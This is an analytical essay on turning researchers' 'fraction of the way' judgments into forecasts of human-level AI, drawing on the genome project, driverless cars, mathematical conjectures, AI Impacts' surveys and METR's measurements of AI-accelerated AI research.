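In 1998 the project's leaders set a target of the end of 2003, based on how many letters remained and how much capacity they planned to add, not on extrapolation from the 6%. They finished eight months early. Their forecast, made at 6% complete, was far more accurate than the one that ITER's 75.8% supported.

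The Human Genome Project's 2003 standard for "complete" covered only the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes, and required fewer than one error in 10,000 letters. The laboratories had read about 99% of that part. About 8% of the whole genome was still missing, mostly in long stretches where the same sequence repeats. The machines of the time read several hundred letters at once, which was too few to tell where each piece of a repetitive stretch belonged.

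A linear extrapolation in 2003 would have put the last 8% of the human genome about a year away. It took 19 years, longer than the first 92%. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the missing sequence in 2022, using newer machines that could read very long stretches of DNA. Few people had worked on it full time in between, so the delay reflects low priority as well as difficulty. But extra effort with the 2003 machines would not have finished the job at the 2003 pace.

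### A proof announced as complete

Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which takes up some 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles.

The project to classify the finite simple groups came close to having a countable total. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein, who became its unofficial manager, set out a program of 16 steps. Work went faster than many colleagues had expected, and in 1983 he announced that the classification was complete.

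One of the 16 steps, on quasithin groups, was not finished. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages that others believed settled it, but he had neither completed nor published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished the step in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages. When Gorenstein announced the classification, it was therefore about 92% complete by page count and 94% complete by steps (15 out of 16).

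Gorenstein's figure was wrong because he counted a step as done based on a draft. Had he counted only published proofs, as a manager using weighted milestones would, he would have seen that the step was still open. Publication is not a perfect test either, since two other mathematicians repaired a smaller omission in 2008.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had produced a version of the proof in which a computer had checked every step. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This confirmed, 43 years after the theorem was announced, that the list was complete. People who had relied on the list since 1983 had therefore not been misled, but anyone who used the announcement to judge how much work remained would have underestimated it by 1,200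 pages.

### Driverless cars and the nines

The effort to build driverless cars never had even a list of steps. Google began its project in 2009. In September 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience such cars within five years. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's head, expected complete autonomy in about two years.

Both had seen cars drive themselves very well. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on automated driving for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, with a friend from Google's project, had made him think the technology was very close.

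Karpathy explains the years that followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. He said each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. During his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

This changes the meaning of percent complete. If a product needs five nines, or 99.999%, and each costs the same, then its progress is the number of nines reached divided by five:

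| Works this often | Nines | Apparent progress | Progress toward 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 99% | 2 | 99% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 99.99% | 80% |

Suppose a team takes two years to build a demonstration that works 90% of the time. Someone who takes this to mean the project is 90% complete would expect the team to finish in less than three months. By Karpathy's rule, the team needs another eight years.

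If the product turns out to need ten times the expected reliability, the number of nines goes from five to six, and the 20% becomes 17%. So an observer can be badly wrong about the final standard and still get a reasonable fraction, provided that each nine takes the same amount of work.

That proviso rests mainly on Karpathy's experience, but some data from California can be used to test it. The state requires companies to report how often a human takes over from a test car's software. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, averaged 1,244 miles per reported takeover in the period to November 2015 and 29,945 in 2020. That is a 24-fold improvement, or about 1.4 nines in five years, somewhat slower than the progress Karpathy described at Tesla. The comparison is loose because companies decided which takeovers to report and the cars drove on different roads in different years.

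Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, eight years after Brin's remark. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that by November 2026 Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running on city streets.

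How complete driverless cars are depends on the goal. If the goal is to drive people around certain cities more safely than a human driver would, Waymo has reached it. If the goal is a car that can go wherever a licensed driver can, the places still to come include freeways, snowbound towns, country roads and most of the world's cities. Karpathy's nines measure reliability under a given set of conditions, so they don't settle the question. Each new set of conditions starts with fewer nines, and nobody has a list of all the sets.

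### Where somebody could count the total

Of the four, only the genome had a total that existed before anyone made a plan. Its length is a fact about human cells, and sequencing more of it does not add to the total. ITER's 18,000 tasks described a plan, and the total changed when the managers found missing items, broke up finished work and chose another milestone. Gorenstein's 16 steps were also a plan, and a mathematician could have found that the theorem needed a seventeenth. Driverless cars have no agreed total.

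Linear extrapolation failed for the genome even though the total was known. It missed by 120 years because the average pace up to 1998 did not reflect the pace the new machines would allow. Knowing the total did let the project's leaders estimate a finish date another way, from the capacity they intended to buy. ITER's managers could also plan their factories' capacity, but they could not plan for cracked pipes in a machine that nobody had built before.

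Even a countable total can mislead when some units are harder than others. For 92% of the human genome, each letter of DNA cost about the same to read once the machines were running, but the remaining 8% needed an instrument that did not yet exist. Nobody can learn this from a count of what is left unless somebody has already tried some of the hard part. ITER's managers had not done so when the project stood at 50.9% complete, with about 1% of the assembly done.

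## Converting a fraction into an arrival date

To turn a fraction into a date, someone has to assume how fast the rest of the work will go. Linear extrapolation uses the average speed so far. If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in d years, its average speed was f/d a year, and 1 − f of the distance remains. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

years remaining = (1 − f) ÷ (f/d) = d(1 − f)/f

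A field that covered 5% in twenty years therefore has 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years to go. The table gives the years remaining for other answers about the same twenty years, and how much sooner the date would come if each answer were one percentage point higher.

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Years remaining | Years saved by one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 480 | 100 |
| 5% | 380 | 67 |
| 6% | 313 | 48 |
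| 10% | 180 | 18 |
| 20% | 80 | 5 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.8 |

Nobody can judge the progress made in twenty years of research to within a percentage point. A researcher who says 5% because it is a round number might mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. The rule converts that range into 780 to 247 years remaining.

Small fractions also make averages misleading. If one researcher says 2% and another 18%, the average answer is 10%, which implies 180 years. But their separate answers imply 980 years and 91 years, which average 536. Medians, which AI Impacts used, largely avoid this problem because a higher fraction always gives an earlier date, so the middle answer stays in the middle.

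The rule needs a starting date as well as a fraction, and Brockman's "70 to 80%" has no obvious one. If 75% of the work took the roughly ten years since OpenAI's founding in December 2015, the rest would take a little over three years. If it took the 70 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, the rest would take about 23 years.

### The same 5% at changing speeds

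Suppose everyone agrees that the first twenty years brought 5% of the progress needed, and disagrees only about speed. An optimist thinks the speed has been doubling every five years and will keep doubling. If the first five years brought progress x, the next three five-year periods brought 2x, 4x and 8x, for a total of 15x. Since 15x is 5%, x is a third of 1%. The table continues the doubling.

| Years since the start | Covered in the last five years | Covered in total |
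|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 1% |
| 15 | 1.33% | 2.33% |
| 20 (now) | 2.67% | 5% |
| 25 | 5.33% | 10.3% |
| 30 | 10.7% | 21% |
| 35 | 21.3% | 42.3% |
| 40 | 42.7% | 85% |

Suppose a project is 5% complete after 20 years and its rate of progress doubles every five years. It would be 85% complete after 40 years, and the next five years would bring another 85%, so the last 15% would take just over a year. The total after t years is (2^(t/5) − 1)/3 percent, which reaches 100% when 2^(t/5) = 301. That gives t = 41.2, about 21 years from now.

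On this path, the fraction has little effect on the arrival date. An estimate of 4% complete leaves 23 years, and 6% leaves 20. The doubling time matters much more, with 13 years remaining if the speed doubles every three years and 39 if it doubles every ten.

A pessimist thinks that the easy results come first and that each halving of the remaining gap takes the same time. The gap shrank from 100% to 95% in the first twenty years, so it shrinks to 95% of its size in every later twenty years too. After n such periods the gap is 0.95^n. It falls to 1% when

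n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8

which is 1,796 years from the start and about 1,780 from now. The field never reaches 100%, because some of the gap always remains.

Karpathy's "march of nines" follows this pattern, since each further nine (90%, 99%, 99.9%) takes the same time. If the first 5% took twenty years, each nine takes about 900 years. The arrival date then depends heavily on how the goal is defined. If the goal requires 90% of the distance, it is about 880 years away, and if it requires all of it, there is no arrival date.

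The genome project sped up and driverless cars slowed down, so both paths are plausible, but only a speedup would be noticeable in the past record. If the speed has been doubling every five years, the first decade brought 1% and the second 4%, which a researcher could notice. If the speed has been steady, each decade brought 2.5%. If it has been slowing as the pessimist thinks, the decades brought 2.53% and 2.47%. Nobody could distinguish steady from slowing progress by judgment, so at 5% complete the record can't show whether the rest will take 380 years or never be finished.

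In the 2016 survey that AI Impacts analyzed, most researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first. They would give that answer whether progress had sped up slightly or a lot, but the arrival date depends on how much it sped up. If the second decade brought 1.5 times as much progress as the first, and each later decade grows by the same ratio, 5% implies about 60 more years. If the ratio is four, 5% implies about 21.

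Whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down also depends on when the period starts. Hanson saw no acceleration over twenty years, but thought it fair to say that progress had slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance.

### Goals that depend on one discovery

Some research goals depend entirely on a single discovery. Suppose that researchers have the same 1% chance of making it every year. The average wait is 100 years, and they have even odds of succeeding within 69. After twenty years of failure, both figures remain the same, because the chance of success in the next year is still 1%. The expected wait is therefore the same whether researchers judge the work to be 5% or 50% done.

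Mathematics provides the best data on how long open research problems take to solve, because both conjectures and their solutions have dates. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. A model that gave each open conjecture a constant 1% chance of being settled each year fitted the data about as well as more complicated models. Hisano and Sornette had too few conjectures to tell these models apart, and they warned that the list leaves out many problems that were settled within a few decades.

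Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* also started from conjectures on Wikipedia and used a statistical method that accounts for those still open. Half of the conjectures remained open after 117 years, which corresponds to about a 0.6% chance of resolution per year. Bergal lists several possible biases. People may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and very hard ones may become famous for their difficulty.

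A good fit for the whole list doesn't show that each conjecture has a constant chance of being settled. Mathematicians settle the easy ones first, which lowers the average chance for those that remain, but the number of mathematicians has grown, which raises it. The two effects may roughly cancel out.

Hisano and Sornette also used their 1% to forecast the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. They gave a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, and two other writers had earlier given 50%, but no proof came by then. The 41% matches a 1% yearly chance over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, so it appears to count the 41 years that had already passed without a proof. For a problem still open in 2012, the same yearly chance gives about 11% by 2024.

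#### Have AI's proofs changed the rate?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's Claude models. Two years earlier, a forecaster using Bergal's rate would have given the conjecture about a 1% chance of being proved in that time. A single famous proof would be weak evidence of a faster rate, since famous conjectures are occasionally proved anyway. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

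The rate has clearly risen, but the size of the increase is much harder to work out because developers announce successes and seldom say which problems their models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao.

Some of the numerators also need correcting. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, but one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating Aletheia's 13 successes as a rate of proof, because they include answers it found in existing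 papers. Aletheia solved four open problems on its own.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers where AI did substantial work. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 are partly solved. An AI assigned those labels based on the papers' own descriptions. Mathematicians rarely write papers about attempts that made no progress, so the list can't supply the missing denominator, the total number of attempts.

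Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the denominator of their success rate before testing any AI systems. Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, chose 68 of 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried each problem with a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

At 1% a year, mathematicians would settle one of 68 conjectures about every 18 months, so the two that Astra settled in one run would have taken them about three years. The comparison is rough because the 1% comes from more famous problems. The same model would also probably not solve two more if someone spent the same money again. With AI, the chance of a proof seems to depend more on new models and larger budgets than on time.

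AI's solutions have also not been independent of one another. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an AI result whose techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. The early pace may not last. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known methods. The unit distance conjecture was an exception.

The historical 1% is therefore no longer a usable forecast for mathematics, and nobody has yet measured the current figure. An estimate of the yearly chance of general AI based on past decades could also become outdated when researchers' tools improve.

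#### One discovery or two hundred

People disagree about whether general AI depends on one discovery. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few big jumps, and he thinks AI progress is unlikely to be lumpy enough for AI to arrive without much warning.

If the goal takes many discoveries, the fraction does carry information, and it carries more when it represents more discoveries. Suppose that over the last twenty years one field made 1 of the 20 discoveries it needs, and another made 10 of the 200 it needs. Both are 5% complete, and the linear rule gives both 380 more years. But if discoveries come at random around a steady average rate, a single discovery is weak evidence of that rate. A 95% range for the average time remaining runs from about 70 to 15,000 years in the first field and from about 210 to 790 in the second.

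### Which areas have to finish

AI research consists of many areas that progress at different speeds, so someone must decide how many of them have to reach human level. Here are five areas with invented fractions for the last twenty years.

| Area | Covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 50% | 20 |
| Language | 40% | 30 |
| Planning | 20% | 80 |
| Handling objects | 10% | 180 |
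| Learning from few examples | 4% | 480 |

If image recognition and language are enough for general AI, it is 30 years away. If it arrives when the median area finishes, as AI Impacts assumed, it is 80 years away. If every area must finish, it is 480 years away. Averaging the five fractions first gives 25%, which implies about 60 years, but only two of the five areas will have finished by then, and none finishes on that date.

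The median rule fits some definitions of general AI badly. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as covering every task, so its arrival date depends on the slowest necessary area. AI Impacts also acknowledged that human-level ability in only a few areas might be enough for people to call the result AGI.

Uncertainty widens the gap between the two rules. Suppose each of the five areas has even odds of reaching human level by 2060, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do is 50%, and the chance that all five do is 1 in 32, or 3%. But the areas are not independent, because deep learning improved both image recognition and language. This raises the chance of all five above 3%, though it probably stays well below 50% if any area depends on a method that nobody has found.

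In 2026, AI may be improving most slowly at judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added more open-ended tasks to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

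AI has progressed faster in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets developers train models on huge numbers of attempts. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, and all three were mostly about programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A forecaster who assumes that AI as a whole is improving as fast as it is at coding will therefore get a date that is too early if general AI also needs good judgment.

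### When AI speeds up AI research

AI can help researchers build better AI, so the remaining progress may come faster than any past record suggests. Until recently, the evidence for this came mostly from people's impressions, which can be badly wrong.

In an early 2025 METR experiment, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, according to Kwa (2026), who works at METR. In a follow-up, METR (2026) concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup, partly because lower pay had changed who took part.

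METR then surveyed people about their own work. Respondents typically said that AI had raised its value by 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, about when the experiment had found a slowdown, they put the gain at 1.3 times.

Kwa used a different approach and estimated the gain from output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic formula, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding produces

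output = √(code × other work)

so eight times the code and the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.83 times the output.

Kwa argues that the mix of code and other work in research must be flexible, in response to the objection that more code may be useless without more of everything else. If every piece of research needed a fixed mix, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code researchers had a use for, but they wrote eight times as much.

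This reply assumes that the extra code was worth writing. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if some of the code was written mainly because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but others at METR disagreed.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up less than researchers do. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55. If researchers become 2.83 times as fast, the company's progress becomes 1.77 times as fast.

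#### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main results:

- Scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.
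- Other ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- The figure is 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Still, METR's estimate is higher than some informed people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

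Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves must have sped up far more than twofold. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three.

Cotra allows for a range of two to three times and assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Researchers' work must then rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra guesses about ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, though METR's experiment showed that such reports can be far off.

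#### What a speed-up does to the date

A single speed-up divides the remaining years by its size. If someone judges that a field covered half the distance in the last ten years, the linear rule gives ten more. METR's central estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up cuts that to a little over five years, while 1.1 times gives about nine and 2.9 times gives under three and a half. If the judgment is instead 5% in twenty years, the linear rule gives 380 more, and doubling the speed still leaves 190.

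The date changes far more if each improvement speeds up the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models this as a series of random waits between improvements, in which each wait is on average a fixed proportion of the one before. To apply the idea to the 5% judgment, suppose that the goal takes 200 equal steps and that researchers finished ten in the last twenty years, or one every two years. There are 190 left. The average time remaining is the sum of the waits:

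| Each wait compared with the one before | Years remaining |
|---|---|
| 1% longer | 1,125 |
| The same | 380 |
| 1% shorter | 170 |
| 5% shorter | 40 |
| 10% shorter | 20 |

When each wait is 5% shorter than the last, the fraction complete has almost no effect on the arrival date. If the goal needed 380 more steps instead of 190, the extra steps would add less than a day, because the 190th step would take about an hour and later ones even less. Such short steps are hard to believe of research that requires experiments. If no step can take less than a month, 190 steps take 49 years and 380 take 65, so the denominator affects the date again.

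METR's study doesn't show whether waits are shrinking steadily, because over a single year, progress that doubled its speed once looks the same as progress that will keep speeding up. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

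Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He breaks the loop into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger.

On the second link, Anthropic got a doubling without a faster increase in compute, which rules out the view that compute strictly limits progress. But Davidson says a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and the third link looks only a little stronger than before. He concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

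### What to ask besides the fraction

A survey that wants dates from fractions needs answers to several other questions:

- When did the period start, and what exactly would count as 100%?
- What are the lowest and highest fractions you would find believable?
- How much of the progress came in the first half of the period, and how much in the second?
- How long do you expect any speeding up or slowing down to continue, and why?
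- How many separate advances does your fraction represent, and could one missing discovery hold up everything else? If so, what is the chance of making it in a given year?
- Which other areas must also reach human level, and which will be last?
- How much faster does AI make your own research, and how did you measure that?

The date can depend as much on how long a trend continues as on the other questions. Suppose a researcher says that a field covered 5% in twenty years, with four times as much progress in the second decade as in the first. If the speed keeps doubling every five years, 21 years remain. If the doubling continues for ten more years and the speed then levels off, the field will be at 21% in ten years and moving at about 3 points a year, so 37 years remain. If the fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 6%, that last estimate becomes a range of 31 to 45 years. These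 estimates apply to general AI only if the researcher expects this field to finish last.

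## What AI researchers answered when asked how far their field had come

AI Impacts applied linear extrapolation to two surveys that asked AI researchers what fraction of the way to human-level AI their field had come. One survey's answers implied human-level AI 372 years after 2020, and the other's implied 36 years. The surveys reached different kinds of researchers, but much of the tenfold gap comes from how the extrapolation treats career length.

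### Hanson's fifteen answers

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012 he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, the branch that relies on probability, and tried to judge how far that branch had come in the 21 years since he first presented a paper on it. His guess of 5–10% came from that visit. He asked a few others there who had spent twenty years in the field, and they roughly agreed.

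Hanson asked how far the field had come in twenty years compared with "how far we have to go to reach human level abilities", and whether progress had sped up. Over the next five years he asked people with at least twenty years in their field, whom he met at conferences, after talks and at private meetings, and added their answers to his blog post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The last column below adds the date when each area would reach human level at its average speed so far.

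| Asked | Who | Area | Covered in 20 years | Change of speed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 2192–2392 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 2192 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | After 3993 |
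| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | Passed |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3994 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 2395 |
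| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 2395 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | Passed |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2196 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2396 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5997 |

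Peter Norvig of Google also replied. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings but gave no fraction of his own.

People in the same or neighboring areas gave very different answers. Cardie gave language 20% in 2013 and Kautz gave it 10% in 2016, which puts their implied dates for reaching human level a century apart. Faltings and Kautz both thought that programs had matched or beaten people since the 1990s at constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions, such as a timetable with no clashes. But Rossi, who worked on constraint reasoning, said 10%. Each respondent had to decide what human level meant. A program that schedules a thousand classes in a second can be superhuman if the goal is to produce the timetable, but primitive if the goal is to understand what it is scheduling.

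Of the nine respondents who mentioned speed, four reported acceleration, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown. Three of the four dated the acceleration to the last few years. AI Impacts still states in its summary of the list that only one person observed acceleration, which was true when the page first appeared in 2014.

Ranking the fifteen answers by the time they leave puts Mitchell's 5% in the middle, and it gives AI Impacts its median:

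- 20 / 0.05 = 400 years for the whole distance
- 400 − 20 = 380 years left in 2012
- 380 − 8 = 372 years left in 2020

With so few answers, the median could easily have been different. If the conference attendees' answers are counted as 7.5%, two more answers of 10% would have cut the median from 372 years to about 240.

The list also leaves out the researchers whose work mattered most in the following decade, since nobody on it named neural networks or machine learning as their area. In the fall of 2012, weeks after Hanson's first post, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon adopted the method.

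Carrying the average speed forward for 372 years also presumably requires computing to keep getting cheaper as fast as it has in the past. In a 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years, and asked how much less progress AI would have made if the price had fallen only fivefold. The median answer was 50% less. A factor of 20 per decade comes to about 10^48 over 372 years, which is physically absurd. Either hardware stops getting cheaper and progress slows, or human-level AI arrives long before anyone needs a fraction of that computing power. Someone who thinks ideas set the pace rather than hardware can reject this argument, and Hanson's respondents gave no reasons for their fractions that would settle the matter.

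Hanson kept to the long figure in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where he took the answers to mean that half of these areas would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and a broadly capable AI probably longer. The last dated addition to his list is from September 2017. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* later used his survey as an example of forecasting from past capabilities, which it contrasted with reasoning from factors such as the resources of the human brain and the supply of training data.

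### The same question in 2016

AI Impacts adopted Hanson's approach as a check on direct questions about dates. For the survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers in the spring of 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the one about fractions.

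According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, respondents named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated "what fraction of the distance" to human level the area had covered since they joined it. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

Hanson always asked about the past twenty years, whereas this question covers however long the respondent has worked in the area. The median time was six years, so a typical respondent was judging progress since 2010.

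Of the respondents, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% said the first half. An appendix to the same paper gives 65% and 11%. The majority's answer is plausible because, for someone with six years' experience, the second half began in 2013, just as neural networks were becoming the dominant approach.

AI Impacts divided each person's years in the area by the fraction, then subtracted the years already worked and four more to get from 2016 to 2020. It reported these medians:

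| Group | Answers | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| A narrower area | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

The last two groups add up to 139 people, although AI Impacts used only 107 answers and describes the groups as a split of the survey data. The number 69 also appears as the count of people with under ten years in their area, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The medians may still be right, but the comparison between broad and narrow areas is less trustworthy than the others.

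That comparison is also odd, as AI Impacts noted. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level, presumably each part of it has too, so the whole should take longer than a typical part. Respondents instead expected the whole to get there 12 years sooner. Those who wrote "machine learning" probably had a looser idea of human level than those who wrote "robotics", and the question let each respondent decide what human level meant.

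Four of the 111 answers were 100% or more, and AI Impacts dropped them because it wanted to know how much work was left in unfinished areas. Counting them as zero years remaining would have moved the median only two places down the ranking, so the exclusion hardly affects the 2016 result. But AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when half of the areas reach human level, so areas already there should count toward that half. The more areas finish, the more excluding them will make the estimated date too late.

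The overall median of 2056 matches a direct forecast, since the median respondent in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years. This is weaker support than it looks, because the match holds for only one way of asking about dates and the two figures describe different events. The first is when half of the areas reach human performance on their own tasks, and the second is when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second should come later, perhaps much later, so the two answers agree only if the respondents were inconsistent or meant less by HLMI than its definition required.

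### Why longer careers gave later dates

In February 2020 AI Impacts discussed the gap between the surveys with Hanson, who pointed out that he had asked only veterans. He suggested filtering the 2016 sample for people with at least twenty years in their area. This raised the median from 36 years to 142 and closed much of the gap, but the higher figure is based on eight people.

AI Impacts offered two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have come recently, so people with long careers average it with slow early years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

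The arithmetic alone could also produce the effect. If everyone reports the same fraction, the linear rule makes the years remaining proportional to the time each person has worked in the area. Someone who says 30% after five years implies another 12 years, and someone who says 30% after twenty years implies another 47.

AI Impacts' analysis gives the implied years for each group, but the fractions can be worked out from them. Counting from 2016 adds four years to each median. The typical time respondents had spent in their area is known only for the whole sample, so the ranges for the subgroups below are guesses.

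| Group | Median years left from 2016 | Typical time in the area | Fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 6 years (reported) | 13% |
| Under 10 years | 28 | 4–5 years | 13–15% |
| 10 years or more | 90 | 12–16 years | 12–15% |
| 20 years or more | 146 | 20–25 years | 12–15% |

The same fraction, about 13%, fits every group, though this is only a rough reconstruction because the median of a ratio need not equal the ratio of two medians. If progress had been steady and human level was 40 years away, a person with five years in the area should have answered 5/45, or 11%, and a person with twenty years 20/60, or 33%. The experienced people do not seem to have answered anything close to 33%.

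One possible reason is that people have a general feeling of being, say, "10 or 15% of the way" and report it regardless of the starting point. The implied date would then mostly reflect how long the respondent has been employed.

The other possibility is that most of the progress came in the last few years. Suppose an area went from 0% to 4% in fifteen years, then reached 14% in the next five. A researcher who arrived at the start correctly answers 14%. One who arrived five years ago has seen 10 of the remaining 96 points covered, and correctly answers 10%. The 86 points still to go will take 123 years at the average speed the first researcher has seen, and 43 at the speed the second has seen. The rule therefore gives dates eighty years apart, even though both researchers judged the progress correctly.

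AI Impacts found that most respondents saw progress accelerate, however long they had worked in the area, which fits this account. If the account is right, the newcomers' date deserves more weight, because their average reflects how fast the field was moving in 2016.

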